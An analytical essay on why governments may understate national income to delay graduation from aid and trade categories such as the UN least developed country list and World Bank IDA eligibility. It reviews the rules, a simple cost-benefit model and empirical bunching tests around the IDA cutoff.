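# Why states understate their development or capability to avoid graduation

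## How graduation works and what a state loses by it

In 2018 and again in 2021, Bangladesh met all three United Nations criteria for leaving the category of least developed countries (LDCs). In October 2026 the UN General Assembly postponed the country's exit to November 2029, as the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reported in *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation postponed by 3 years to November 2029*.

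Graduation is a state's move out of a group with favourable terms or lighter duties once it meets set criteria. A state that belongs to such a group has favourable status. The criteria normally contain a threshold, the value of an indicator at which a state's classification changes. The least developed country (LDC) category is one of the older groups of this kind. The UN General Assembly created it in 1971, with 25 members, for low-income countries that face severe structural obstacles to development. Its members get duty-free access to most rich countries' markets, a dedicated climate fund and discounts on their UN contributions. Other groups give their members cheap loans, or extra years to comply with an environmental treaty. A treaty on artificial intelligence that imposed heavier duties on states with more computing power would divide states in a similar way, but no such treaty exists.

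### Four responses to an approaching threshold

A state loses benefits when it graduates, so a government approaching a threshold has a reason to cross it late. The simplest way is to ask for a delay, as Bangladesh did. The government accepts the figures and the criteria but argues that it needs more time. If the deciding body agrees, it grants a deferral, which formally postpones a graduation for which the state already qualifies.

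A government can also dispute the classification by arguing that the figures are wrong or that the indicators miss something important about the country. Under the LDC procedure, officials share their preliminary data with the country before the deciding review so that the two sides can resolve discrepancies, according to the *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, 2024). The government may then present its views at a meeting and again in writing.

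Statistical management is less visible. The government influences the data, the method or the unit measured so that the state keeps its classification. For example, it might delay a revision of the national accounts that it expects to raise measured income. Every figure it publishes in the meantime can be correct under the old method. Understating is a narrower practice in which the state reports a figure lower than its own best estimate.

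Real restraint means keeping actual output or capability below the threshold and reporting it accurately. Holding down national income would be a very expensive way to keep a tariff preference. But limiting a regulated chemical or a weapon can require little sacrifice, and may be just what the treaty's drafters wanted.

Of these behaviours, only understating is deceptive by definition. Postponing a revision is harder to judge, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is delaying it for lack of trained staff or for the sake of a loan. Requests and disputes can also contain falsehoods, as when a government exaggerates its banks' troubles, but these don't change the indicator. A state that practises real restraint may hide its motive without hiding any figures.

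### The rules of the main regimes

A government's room for each response depends on who produces the indicator and who decides. Several regimes rely on gross national income (GNI) per capita, a country's total income divided by its population. One is the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to poorer countries. Another is the DAC list, on which the Development Assistance Committee of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, names the countries to which spending counts as official aid. The World Trade Organization (WTO), the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and the UN climate convention work on other principles.

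| Regime | Indicator and threshold | Who produces the figure | Who decides | What the state loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDC category | Two of three criteria at two consecutive three-yearly reviews. In 2024: GNI per capita of $1,306 or more; human assets index of 66 or more; vulnerability index of 32 or less | UN statisticians and agencies, from national accounts, surveys and other data | An expert committee recommends, the UN Economic and Social Council endorses, the General Assembly sets the date | LDC trade preferences, flexibility under WTO rules, LDC funds, UN budget discounts |
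| IDA | GNI per capita above a cutoff ($1,365 in fiscal year 2027), plus creditworthiness | National statistical offices and the World Bank | World Bank | Grants and the cheapest loans |
| DAC list | World Bank high-income status for three consecutive years (above $13,845 in 2023) | National statistical offices and the World Bank | OECD Development Assistance Committee | Eligibility for official aid |
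| WTO developing-country status | None: the member declares its own status | Nobody | The member, though others can contest its use of particular provisions | Longer deadlines and lighter commitments |
| Trade preference schemes | Varies; for the EU and Canada, World Bank upper-middle-income status for several years | National statistical offices and the World Bank | The importing country or bloc | Reduced tariffs |
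| Montreal Protocol, Article 5 | For developing countries, yearly consumption of CFCs and halons below 0.3 kg per head | The state, in reports to the treaty's secretariat | The meeting of the parties, under the treaty's rule | Ten extra years to comply, and money from the treaty's fund |
| UN climate convention annexes | None: lists of named countries, dating from 1992 | Nobody | The conference of the parties, with the approval of the state concerned | Freedom from the targets and stricter reporting of developed countries |

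Under the WTO's practice and the climate annexes, a country's status does not depend on an indicator that it could understate. A country that has grown rich can keep its old status by declining to give it up. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, relies on a quantity that the state itself reports.

The LDC rules are the most elaborate. The human assets index combines six equally weighted indicators of health and education, and the vulnerability index uses eight, including remoteness, export concentration and the share of people living in drylands. A country can qualify on income alone if its income is high enough ($3,918 in 2024, three times the ordinary threshold). The expert committee, whose 24 members serve in a personal capacity, may withhold its recommendation if it doubts that the progress will last. A preparatory period of three to five years follows the decision. Since the two reviews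 are three years apart, a country normally has about six years between first meeting the criteria and leaving.

UN DESA explains that a government must consent to its country joining the LDC category, but not to its leaving. Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe all objected to inclusion after the committee found that they met the criteria, Zimbabwe at five reviews between 2006 and 2018. So some eligible governments don't want the status, despite its benefits. Countries also move through the graduation process slowly. UN DESA's *The LDC category* (2025) counted 44 members, of which six had a graduation date and eight more had met the graduation criteria at least once.

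The World Bank bases IDA eligibility on creditworthiness as well as income. A country must have income below the cutoff "and/or" lack the creditworthiness to borrow from the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the arm of the Bank that lends on harder terms. Accounts differ on what happens above the cutoff. Sofia Tsarsitalidou writes in *The Double Edged of IDA Aid on Conflict and Governance* (2025), a policy brief from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, that countries graduate after three consecutive years above it. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, describes two criteria for eligibility and about a dozen considerations for graduation, including poverty, population, life expectancy and fragility, any of which can justify continued access. The second account fits better with UN DESA's description, in which IDA countries above the cutoff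 continue to borrow on less generous terms. Because crossing the cutoff does not by itself end access, states have less incentive to stay below it.

The DAC list is closer to a mechanical rule. Income has been the general test since 2005, though members of the European Union and countries with a firm date for joining are excluded from the list. The OECD can also put a graduated country back on the list as soon as new data show that its income has fallen below the threshold, as it did with Palau, which left in 2021 and returned in 2022.

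### What a state loses

The size of the loss varies widely between countries. Bangladesh stood to lose a great deal. According to Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment*, another Bangladeshi press report, 73 percent of the country's exports benefit from LDC preferences and would otherwise face an average tariff of 12.5 percent. Across all LDCs, more than $70 billion of goods entered foreign markets under such preferences, according to UN DESA, and the European Union accounted for $37.3 billion of this in 2022. But an LDC that exports little, or that already has another trade agreement with its main customers, could lose little from the tariff change.

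Some benefits continue after graduation. The EU and the United Kingdom each allow a three-year transition, which could extend Bangladesh's duty-free access to the EU into 2032, according to *UN Extends Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation to 2029* in the trade publication Textalks. Bangladesh would also keep any benefits it receives as a poor country rather than as an LDC, because LDC status, IDA access and eligibility for official aid are separate. In April 2024, the World Bank classed 20 of the then 45 LDCs as lower-middle-income countries and one as upper-middle-income.

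When a country at the top of the income range leaves the DAC list, donors can still give it money, but they can no longer count that money as official aid. The OECD acknowledges that most donors have no other funding stream to replace it. In 2023 the OECD expected Guyana and Panama to be the next countries to leave, after the list's 2026 review. In 2021 Guyana received $139 million in net official aid and Panama received $91 million.

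Several of these decisions often use the same income figure. In UN DESA's comparison, based mostly on 2022 data, the LDC threshold is $1,306 and the IDA threshold is $1,315. The thresholds are higher for the vaccine alliance Gavi ($1,810), the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria ($4,465), and official aid ($13,845). Most of these bodies add other tests or wait several years. A growing country therefore tends to lose its benefits one at a time, and a government with a reason to hold down its reported income at one threshold may have the same reason at another a decade later.

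### How GNI per capita is made

Three groups contribute to the income figure. The national statistical office compiles the accounts in local currency, under international standards. It starts from gross domestic product, subtracts the income that goes to non-residents (such as foreign investors' profits) and adds the income that residents earn abroad. Demographers supply the population figure. The World Bank converts the result into dollars using its Atlas method, which smooths out swings in the exchange rate. UN DESA uses the same method for the LDC category but does its own calculation.

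The Atlas method replaces the current exchange rate with an average over three years:

A = (e₀ + e₁ × d₁ + e₂ × d₂) ÷ 3

GNI per capita in dollars = (GNI in local currency ÷ population) ÷ A

Here e₀ is this year's exchange rate in local currency per dollar, and e₁ and e₂ are the rates one and two years earlier. The factors d₁ and d₂ correct the older rates for inflation. Each is the rise in the country's prices since that year divided by the rise in international prices, which the Bank measures as a weighted average of price changes in China, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the euro area.

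An invented country has a GNI of 140,000 local units per head, a steady exchange rate of 100 units to the dollar, and inflation equal to the international rate. Its GNI per capita is $1,400, just above IDA's cutoff of $1,365. If the statistical office leaves out 3 percent of income, the figure drops to $1,358, below the cutoff. A population estimate that is 3 percent too high has almost the same effect. If everyone reports honestly but the currency slides to 130 per dollar in the latest year, the average rate rises to 110 and GNI per capita falls to $1,273. In practice the fall would be somewhat smaller, because devaluation usually raises prices and therefore income in local currency. An ordinary currency crisis can thus lower a country's figure more than a modest falsification would, which makes it hard to infer intent from a figure just below a threshold.

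The government has the most influence at the start of this chain. It pays the statistical office, decides how often to run the surveys behind the accounts, and can hurry or delay a change of method. It can also affect the measure of domestic inflation, which is used in the conversion. It has no say over the conversion formula or the Bank's income thresholds, which rise each year with international inflation to stay constant in real terms. If the accounts are late or missing, the Bank's staff may make their own estimate.

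The World Bank's *FY26 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* lists revisions to national accounts methods and data among the factors that change a country's income figure, along with growth, inflation, exchange rates and population. In its July 2026 update, the World Bank mentioned an economy that was 10 percent larger than previously thought. Near IDA's cutoff, a revision of that size would be about $137 per head. A government that wanted to stay below the cutoff could keep its reported income lower by that amount for a while by leaving an outdated method in place, without falsifying the accounts.

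The same tactic is less effective for the LDC category. The UN averages income over three years, so understating one year's income by 9 percent lowers the final figure by only about 3 percent. The UN's own demographers produce the population figures. For the human assets index, groups of international agencies estimate child mortality and stunting from surveys they judge good enough, adjusting for differences in quality. A government can obstruct a survey, but it does not produce these estimates. Parts of the vulnerability index, such as remoteness, depend mostly on geography.

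Bangladesh shows that income can matter very little. Ajker Patrika reports that at the 2024 review the country had a GNI per capita of $2,684 and scored 77.5 for human assets and 21.9 for vulnerability. Bangladesh would have met two of the three criteria, enough to graduate, even if it had reported no income. IDA's cutoff and the DAC list depend far more on income, so understating national accounts could in principle change the result there.

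## When understating pays: the theory

A government that is able to lower its reported income will do so only if it expects to gain. What it gains is another year of benefits. On the other side are the risk that somebody exposes the false figure, the penalty that would follow, and the cost of looking poorer than the country really is. As a rule, a state understates when

L > p(u)F + C(u)

Here u is the understatement needed to stay below the threshold, as a share of true income. L is the yearly benefit the state would lose by graduating, p(u) is the chance of exposure, and F is the penalty for being exposed. C(u) is the loss of credit, investment and prestige that the state suffers even if everybody believes the figure. Both p and C normally rise with u.

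Economists model tax evasion in much the same way. *'Hold that Ghost'* (Foremny, Jofre-Monseny and Solé-Ollé, 2015) adapts an evasion model to Spanish municipalities, which receive grants according to their registered population and so have a reason to overstate it. The penalty in this model also grows with the misstatement, because nobody can pass off a massive error as an accident. A municipality also loses the extra grant if the central government detects the excess. The rule above is simpler because F is fixed and includes any benefits the state has to repay.

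### A worked example

Suppose a country has a true GNI per capita of $1,230 and faces a cutoff of $1,195, which was IDA's level in 2011. Its income grows by 6 percent a year and the cutoff by 2 percent, so the understatement it needs grows every year. With t = 0 in the first year,

u = 1 − (1,195 ÷ 1,230) × (1.02 ÷ 1.06)ᵗ

Let L be $100 million, F $400 million and C zero. These amounts, and the chances of exposure below, are invented.

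| Year | True income | Cutoff | Understatement needed | Chance of exposure | Expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,230 | $1,195 | 2.8% | 5% | $20m | $80m |
| 2 | $1,304 | $1,219 | 6.5% | 15% | $60m | $40m |
| 3 | $1,382 | $1,243 | 10.0% | 30% | $120m | −$20m |

Understating is worthwhile for only the first two years. The motive would last much longer in a slower-growing country. If income grew at 2 percent, the same rate as the cutoff, an understatement of 2.8 percent would be enough to avoid graduation every year.

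The table treats each year separately, but it is awkward to stop understating income too. If the government returns to honest figures in the third year, its reported income jumps from $1,219 to $1,382, more than 13 percent. It may prefer to introduce a new method then and attribute the jump to better statistics.

Setting C to zero also makes understating look more worthwhile than it is. If lenders saw a smaller economy and charged 0.4 percentage points more interest, a government with $10 billion of debt would pay an extra $40 million a year, which would cancel the gain in year 2. Governments also like to report growth to voters and investors, and for many of them this motive may be stronger than the motive to understate.

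The penalty, however, can arrive so late that another government pays it. After its default in 2001, Argentina issued securities that paid their holders extra if the economy grew fast enough. The national statistical institute, Indec, announced growth of 3 percent for 2013, below the minimum of about 3.2 percent, which saved the government $3.5 billion, according to MercoPress' *Argentine economy expands 3% thus saving 3.5bn in payments to bonds* (2014). Investors sued in London over the effect of a change in the base year of the GDP figures. In *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, the judge, Picken (2023), found for them on the wording of the contract. He expressly declined to consider their allegation that Argentina had produced the figures in bad faith, so the case does not establish that Argentina understated its growth. The court ordered Argentina to pay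 about €1.3 billion, plus interest from December 2014, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina loses US$1.5-billion UK case over GDP-linked bonds*. The judgment came nine years after the announcement, and such a delay matters for F because a minister who expects to be out of office by then may give even a large penalty little weight.

### Sudden and gradual losses

The example assumes that the state loses the whole $100 million as soon as its reported income passes the cutoff. Economists call such a jump a notch. A kink is milder because crossing the threshold changes only the rate at which a person pays tax or loses benefits on income above it.

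If donors instead withdrew the $100 million evenly as income rose from $1,195 to $1,695, a country at $1,230 would lose only $7 million. Hiding the extra $35 per head would not pay, because it would save $7 million but carry an expected penalty of $20 million.

Pakistan's income tax allowed a direct comparison of notches and kinks. Each bracket applied its rate to a taxpayer's whole income, so a person who earned slightly more could take home less. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, examined the records of all personal income tax filers for 2006 to 2008 and found sharp clusters of taxpayers just below the notches and unusually few just above. A 2008 reform effectively removed the notches for wage earners by letting them choose a schedule with kinks instead. The clusters then disappeared, and though small ones sometimes appeared at the new kinks, they were not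 statistically significant.

The Spanish grants contain a notch as well. When a municipality passes 5,000 residents, its grant rises by 17 percent for every resident, which was worth about €85,000 a year in 2005. Foremny and colleagues found too few municipalities just below the line and too many above it, which they attribute mainly to padded registers rather than to people moving house. In the best-known case, an audit of Santa Cruz de Tenerife found nearly 15,000 registered residents, about 7 percent of the population, who existed only on paper or had left.

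A benefit can also be phased out over time instead of with income, which weakens the motive to understate less than one might expect. IDA works roughly this way. *Income Thresholds and Aid Responses*, a conference draft by Knack, Xu and Zou (2013), reports that the World Bank's projections assume new lending stops five years after a country crosses the cutoff. If the $100 million falls by $20 million a year for five years, a state that delays its crossing by one year gains $20 million in each of those years, or $100 million in total. But a government with only two years left in office would count just $40 million, which covers the expected penalty in the first year of the example but not in the second.

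### What the rule predicts

With L at $100 million and F at $400 million, understating pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. In the example, the chance reaches 25 percent when the state has to hide about 9 percent of its income, so countries with true incomes between $1,195 and roughly $1,310 would all report figures just under the cutoff. This would produce bunching, an unusual concentration of observations on the favourable side of a threshold, with a gap on the other side.

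Holding down actual income is too expensive to explain such a pattern in income data. A country of 20 million people that cut its actual income by $35 a head would lose $700 million to save $100 million of aid.

The motive to understate may exist even if no bunching appears. Kleven and Waseem found that about 90 percent of the wage earners who stood to gain by earning slightly less did not react, and neither did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Many were probably unaware of the notch or misunderstood it. In Spain, only about 10 percent of the municipalities within reach of the 5,000 line crossed it. Imperfect control over the reported figure also blurs the pattern. When Foremny and colleagues added random population changes to a simulation of their model, some municipalities ended up just short of the line. Exchange rates add similar noise to national income figures. Bunching is also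 harder to detect among countries because only a few dozen are near an aid threshold, while researchers can study thousands of municipalities or taxpayers.

The rule also predicts more bunching among states that depend heavily on the benefit, because their L is larger relative to the costs. For this reason, *Does it pay to be poor?* (Kerner, Jerven and Beatty, 2017) separates aid-dependent countries from others when it tests income data. L is the loss the government expects. Knack and colleagues estimate that aid from all donors falls by roughly 20 percent after a country passes IDA's cutoff, but they point out that a government would have a weaker motive if it didn't know how other donors react.

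Finally, understated figures should rise in later revisions, because the motive to understate weakens once a state has graduated and statisticians eventually add what was left out. Upward revisions are weak evidence on their own, since national accounts figures often rise when statisticians start to measure new industries or informal trade. The theory predicts larger upward revisions for countries near a threshold than for similar countries far from one.

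### How the design of the rules changes the motive

Three-year averaging delays when a growing country crosses the cutoff, because the average includes earlier, poorer years. If the example country had already been growing at 6 percent, its average in year 1 would be $1,162, below the cutoff. In year 2 it would have to understate by 2.9 percent. In year 3 it would have to understate by 10.7 percent, because the average would still include the accurate figure from year 1. With the same invented penalties, understating would then be worthwhile for one year instead of two. A government that anticipated this could spread smaller understatements over all three years, but it would have to start taking risks before it gained anything.

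Requiring three consecutive years above a threshold, as the DAC list does, can make one well-timed understatement more valuable, even if drafters chose the rule out of caution. If one year below the line restarts the count, a single false figure may secure three more years of benefits. An understatement of 10 percent in year 3 would still carry an expected penalty of $120 million, but it could now protect $300 million in benefits.

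Where several criteria apply, the gain from understating income depends on how likely income is to decide the outcome. If that chance is only one in five, the expected gain in the example is $20 million, no more than the expected penalty even in year 1. According to *Moving Up the Ladder*, a study of IDA's graduation policy, the World Bank widened its list of considerations after several countries had graduated and then returned in the 1990s. Knack and colleagues note that Bolivia stayed eligible above the income cutoff because it was not creditworthy enough, while China graduated before reaching the cutoff because it was creditworthy. But softer criteria give a government more to argue about, and it may exaggerate its debt problems instead of understating its income.

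Outside data make understating more likely to be exposed. If better checks doubled every probability in the table, the expected penalty in year 2 would be $120 million, and understating would pay only in year 1. The Spanish evidence fits this. After the 2001 census exposed large discrepancies, the national statistics office made municipalities justify or correct their figures, and from 2005 it required immigrants from outside the EU to renew their registration every two years. Over-reporting at the 5,000 line almost disappeared after 2005.

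Choosing an indicator that is harder to falsify can have a similar effect. *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015) estimates that taxing Pakistani companies on turnover instead of profit reduces evasion by up to 60 to 70 percent of corporate income. National income has no such easy substitute. International standards allow several methods for many economic statistics, and the results can differ enormously. *Many shades of wrong* (Aragão and Linsi, 2022) cites an extreme case in which the value of foreign stakes in unlisted Danish companies ranged from 22 to 156 percent of GDP, depending on the method. An outsider whose own estimate of income could be off by 5 percent has little chance of proving an understatement of 2.8 percent.

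If deferrals are easy to get, the government has an honest alternative to understating its income. When asking gives it an even chance of another year, understating adds only $50 million to what it could expect from asking alone. That is enough to cover the expected penalty in year 1 but not in year 2. A long deferral also means that a small understatement will no longer be enough later, because income keeps growing in the meantime. After a three-year deferral, the example country would need to hide more than 13 percent of its income.

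### Whether a government can get the figure it wants

Governments are divided, although the theory so far has treated the state as a single decision-maker that knows its true income and chooses what to report. The finance ministry may want the aid while the president wants to announce strong growth, and the statisticians who compile the income figure may refuse to change it for either of them.

Argentina's experience shows how much trouble understating inflation can cause. By 2007, payments on 39 percent of the country's public debt rose with an official price index, so the government had a large financial reason to report low inflation. From 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, pressed Indec's staff for the addresses of the shops where they collected prices. Aragão and Linsi presume that he wanted to pressure the shopkeepers. The staff refused, as the law entitled them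 to, and also rejected the changes he then proposed to the method. In January 2007 the government replaced the head of the price index with a loyalist, and the official figures soon began to diverge from two independently calculated provincial indices. Businesses began using other measures of inflation, the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina's data, and Indec's other statistics lost their credibility too.

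This is a serious objection to the simple rule. An order to falsify creates witnesses, so p may be high even when u is small, and the damage can spread to figures the government did not alter. It also took a determined government months to succeed, and a less powerful one might have failed.

But governments have less obvious methods than falsifying data. Aragão and Linsi studied Argentina's inflation, Brazil's debt and deficit, and Greece's deficit, and found that governments rarely published a number their statisticians knew to be wrong. More often they chose a convenient estimate where nobody knew the true figure, picked a favourable method from those the standards permit, or rearranged the transactions that went into the indicator. The governments in these cases were all caught, so the cases can't show how common any of these practices is.

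A government that wants its income to look low can put off a revision or fund other surveys first. This requires no false figure, so there is no order to leak and no lie to expose, and p(u)F may be close to zero even when u is large. For a poor country with a weak statistical office, such delay is probably more plausible than understating.

Neglect leaves different evidence, however, because a government that neglects its statistics can't control how far below the cutoff its reported income falls. If an outdated method missed 11 percent of the example country's income, the country would stay below the cutoff for all three years, but its reported income would be about $100 under in the first year and $13 under in the third. Researchers would see late crossings and large revisions, with little bunching just below the cutoff. They would also see slow revisions in poor countries far from any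 threshold, where the statistics office lacks money. To attribute the delay to aid, they would have to show that countries close to a cutoff revise later than equally poor countries further away.

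## Tests for understated income at the World Bank's aid threshold

If governments understate income to keep cheap loans, unusually many countries should report incomes just under IDA's cutoff. Knack and colleagues tested this with income data that statisticians had been revising for years, and found no significant excess. Kerner and colleagues also examined the figures as the World Bank first published them, and found a suspicious pattern there, but only among countries that depended heavily on aid.

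### How much aid a country loses

Estimates of how much aid a country loses after crossing the cutoff differ widely. Knack and colleagues estimate a fall of roughly 20 percent, while Galiani, Knack and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Aid on Growth*, estimate 59 percent. The two papers share three authors and use the same databases for 1987 to 2010, but they measure the fall differently.

The 20 percent is a fall in dollars of aid. Knack and colleagues followed 93 countries over eight three-year periods and controlled for income, population, political freedom and the quality of policy. A country received about 27 percent more aid when it had been below the cutoff in the previous period than when it had been above it, which is equivalent to 21 percent less when it had been above. About a third of the crossings were downward, because a country's income shrank or failed to keep up with the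 cutoff. The calculation assumes that donors react equally strongly to crossings in both directions, which Knack and colleagues doubt. Galiani and colleagues, citing a history of IDA, report that it was often reluctant to take countries back. If so, including the downward crossings makes the estimated loss of aid from graduating too small.

The 59 percent figure is the fall in aid as a share of GNI, based on 35 countries that crossed the threshold from below. This share can fall even if no donor cuts aid. If a country's GNI rises from $10 billion to $12 billion while aid stays at $800 million, the share drops from 8 to 6.7 percent. Galiani and colleagues remove much of this effect by holding real GDP per head constant, but some of the effect may remain because a stronger currency raises GNI in dollars without raising real GDP. They also treat a country as permanently above the threshold once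 it first crosses, while the earlier paper reclassifies countries that fall back below it.

Simple averages show a much smaller decline. In the same 35 countries, aid fell from an average of 8.5 percent of GNI before the crossing to 7.4 percent afterwards, a drop of 13 percent. The larger figure is an estimate of how much less aid each country received than it otherwise would have, given its income, population and worldwide trends in aid. It also averages proportional changes, so a country that loses most of a very small aid budget counts as much as a large recipient.

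In this sample, aid averages about 8 percent of GNI. At that rate, a country with a GNI of $10 billion would receive $800 million a year. It would lose $160 million of that if aid fell by 20 percent, and about $470 million if aid fell by 59 percent. IDA supplied only about 9 percent of the aid to these countries, so most of the loss would come from cuts by other donors.

Those donors reacted very differently. Knack and colleagues estimate that Japan gave nearly three times as much to a country below the cutoff as to the same country above it, while Germany gave over 40 percent less. US aid showed no clear response. A government therefore stood to lose much more by crossing the cutoff if Japan was its main donor than if Germany was. Donors seem to have followed the IDA cutoff in particular, since aid showed no clear change at the World Bank's boundary between low and lower-middle income, which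 the Bank does not use to allocate IDA money.

### How the density test works

Knack, Galiani and their colleagues looked for bunching with a test that the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the year's cutoff from each country's GNI per capita. A country with $1,150 in 2010, when the cutoff was $1,175, gets a distance of −$25. Each country supplies one observation per year.
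2. Draw a smooth curve through the observations below the cutoff, showing how densely they lie at each distance. Draw another curve for the observations above it. A single curve for both sides would smooth over any break.
3. Compare the heights of the two curves at the cutoff.
4. Estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. Knack and colleagues did this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data and recalculating the difference for each.

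The result is

jump = density just above the cutoff − density just below it

If governments understate their incomes to stay eligible, observations move from the right of the cutoff to the left and the jump is negative. Without understatement, the jump should be close to zero.

Measuring the distance from each year's cutoff lets researchers pool data from 1987, when the cutoff was $580, with data from 2010. The distances are in dollars, however, so they aren't fully comparable across years. A $50 gap was about 9 percent of the cutoff in 1987 and 4 percent in 2010.

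The test assumes that honest figures would spread smoothly across the cutoff. This is plausible because the World Bank chose the level to ration scarce funds and has since adjusted it only for inflation. But losing aid may itself slow a country's growth, which would keep the country just above the cutoff for more years, and the extra observations there could hide some bunching below. Galiani and colleagues estimate that annual growth was about 2.4 percentage points lower from roughly four years after a country crossed the cutoff. The distortion is probably small, since a country whose income rises 4 percent a year faster than the cutoff will be about 17 percent above it by then.

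Researchers can also estimate how many observations have moved. As the World Bank's Development Impact blog explains, they fit a curve to the data outside the suspected range of manipulation and extend it across that range to estimate what honest reporting would have produced. The density test is simpler but only shows whether there is a break.

### No significant bunching in the revised data

Knack and colleagues applied the density test to every country that had been eligible for IDA at any time between 1987 and 2010. This gave them 1,895 observations from 95 countries. The estimated jump was −0.00012, with a p-value of 0.144. If there were no real break, chance would still produce a jump at least this large about one time in seven. Researchers usually call a result significant only if that probability is below one in twenty.

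These figures come from a 2013 conference draft that the authors asked readers not to cite, so they are best treated as provisional. *Interactions among donors' aid allocations* (Knack, Xu and Zou 2014), the version that the World Bank published, also reports no evidence of bunching.

The jump looks tiny because density is normally measured as the share of all observations per dollar of income. On that basis, a jump of −0.00012 in a sample of 1,895 means about 23 fewer observations in a $100 band above the cutoff than in an equal band below it, or roughly one fewer country a year over 24 years.

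The draft also seems to misinterpret the sign of the jump. It describes a negative jump as the opposite of what bunching would produce, but it measures the jump from left to right, so a negative value means fewer observations above the cutoff than below it, as bunching predicts. Either the interpretation is wrong, or the subtraction was done in the other direction and the draft describes it incorrectly.

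If the stated direction is correct, the estimate points towards bunching below the cutoff. A one-sided test for bunching would then give a p-value of about 0.07, assuming the reported p-value is two-sided. This would still be weak evidence of bunching, but it would reassure donors less than the draft suggests.

Galiani and colleagues sorted the observations into $100 bands and saw no pile-up in the band just below the cutoff. They also found no significant jump in a density test. These results add little independent support because they come from the same group of countries, the same years and the same income database.

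They checked for understated income because their paper uses the crossing of the cutoff as a natural experiment to measure how aid affects growth, and the method could fail if governments choose when to cross. They argue that understating would in any case have worked against their main finding. A government that stopped understating after it crossed would report unusually fast growth just as its aid fell, making aid look less useful than it was.

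Galiani and colleagues also give three reasons to think that manipulation is uncommon:

- World Bank staff often adjust the national accounts, and governments can't fully predict these adjustments or the exchange rates and population estimates that the Bank uses.
- Governments don't know exactly how far the cutoff will rise with inflation each year.
- A country above the cutoff may stay eligible anyway if the Bank considers it a poor credit risk.

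The third point weakens the motive to understate. The other two mainly make it hard to land just under the cutoff, and a cautious government could respond by understating more. If a government aimed for 15 percent below the cutoff, its figure for 2010 would have been about $175 below. The extra observations would then spread over a wide range, and the density test could detect only the gap above the cutoff.

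The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. According to the list in the draft, only 39 countries crossed the cutoff in either direction during these years. A country that stays slightly below the cutoff for five years adds five observations, but all five may result from one decision. Some crossings also have nothing to do with reporting. Indonesia rose above the cutoff in 1994, fell below it in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis, and rose above it again in 2004.

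### A pattern in the first-printed figures

Statisticians revise national accounts long after first publishing them. Galiani and colleagues downloaded their income data in August 2012, so the figures for 1990 could include two decades of corrections. But the World Bank and other donors could only use the figures they had at the time. A government that understated its income in 1990 could therefore have kept its aid, even if the understatement does not appear in the 2012 data.

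For this reason, Kerner and colleagues ran their tests on both the heavily revised data in the World Bank's public database and the much less revised figures in old printed editions of the *World Bank Atlas*. They also tested aid-dependent countries separately from the others.

In the *Atlas* figures, aid-dependent countries' incomes were distributed around the IDA cutoff as one would expect if those countries were managing their data. Other countries showed no such pattern, and in the revised figures the aid-dependent countries didn't either. Kerner and colleagues conclude that later revisions had removed most and perhaps all of the bias.

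They call the behaviour "aid-seeking data management". Like statistical management in general, it need not involve false figures.

The result held up under a variety of statistical models, but it was somewhat sensitive to the removal of individual countries, which is a real weakness. For example, if a group had 40 observations just below the cutoff and 25 just above it, and one country supplied ten of those below, removing that country would leave 30 against 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The sensitivity may mean that only a few governments understated their income, or that a few countries were close to the cutoff for years for ordinary reasons.

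An earlier version of the study, *Are Development Statistics Manipulable?* (Kerner, Jerven and Beatty, 2014), was more cautious, calling its findings "more suggestive than definitive". It also examined countries that outsiders considered trustworthy, on the theory that such countries could more easily manipulate their data, but its main finding again concerned countries that depended on aid.

| Study | Income figures | Countries | Bunching below the cutoff |
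|---|---|---|---|
| Knack and colleagues | Revised | All that were ever eligible for IDA, 1987–2010 | Not significant |
| Galiani and colleagues | Revised | The same | Not significant |
| Kerner and colleagues | Revised | Aid-dependent and others | No evidence |
| Kerner and colleagues | First printed | Aid-dependent | Consistent with bunching, but sensitive to individual countries |
| Kerner and colleagues | First printed | Others | No evidence |

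### How both results can be right

The studies don't contradict each other. Both found no evidence of understated income in revised data, and the only positive result comes from figures that Knack, Galiani and their colleagues did not test.

An invented example shows how a real effect could go undetected. Suppose 200 observations have true incomes within $100 of the cutoff, half on each side. Forty of them are from aid-dependent countries, also half on each side. In ten of the 20 aid-dependent observations with true incomes above the cutoff, the country understates its income and appears just below it.

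In the first printing, the aid-dependent observations split 30 to 10. If each had an equal chance of landing on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 tries. The full sample splits 110 to 90, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time, so a test of all the countries together would find nothing significant. Correcting the ten figures makes both splits even.

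Pooling countries dilutes the effect further because many of them have no reason to understate their income. Small island economies can stay in IDA even if their income is above the cutoff. Countries behind on their repayments to IDA can't get new loans whether their income is above or below it.

It is less clear whether revisions are large enough to erase the pattern. Galiani and colleagues call most changes to past data minor, while Kerner and colleagues say the downloadable figures are heavily revised. Even a minor revision may be enough near the cutoff. A country that reported $1,150 in 2010 needed an upward revision of only 2.2 percent to cross it.

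If revisions move figures randomly in both directions, they could also erase a cluster that arose by chance and had nothing to do with understating. Researchers who test several groups of countries in two versions of the data are more likely to find a pattern somewhere. This worries me less than it would in a study without a theory, since the pattern appeared in the group with the strongest motive to understate and in the figures that affected aid.

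Sorting countries by aid dependence can create a similar pattern even when every country reports honestly. Donors cut aid to countries that cross the cutoff, so some countries just above it drop out of the aid-dependent group, which then has too few members above the cutoff. The distortion would be strongest in the first-printed figures, because donors reacted to those figures when they cut aid. Researchers can largely avoid it by sorting countries by the aid they received years earlier.

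On balance, the evidence is consistent with some aid-dependent countries modestly understating their income, and later revisions correcting the figures. It does not suggest that most countries near the cutoff do this. The null results in revised data do not show that understating is rare, because the revisions may have removed the evidence.

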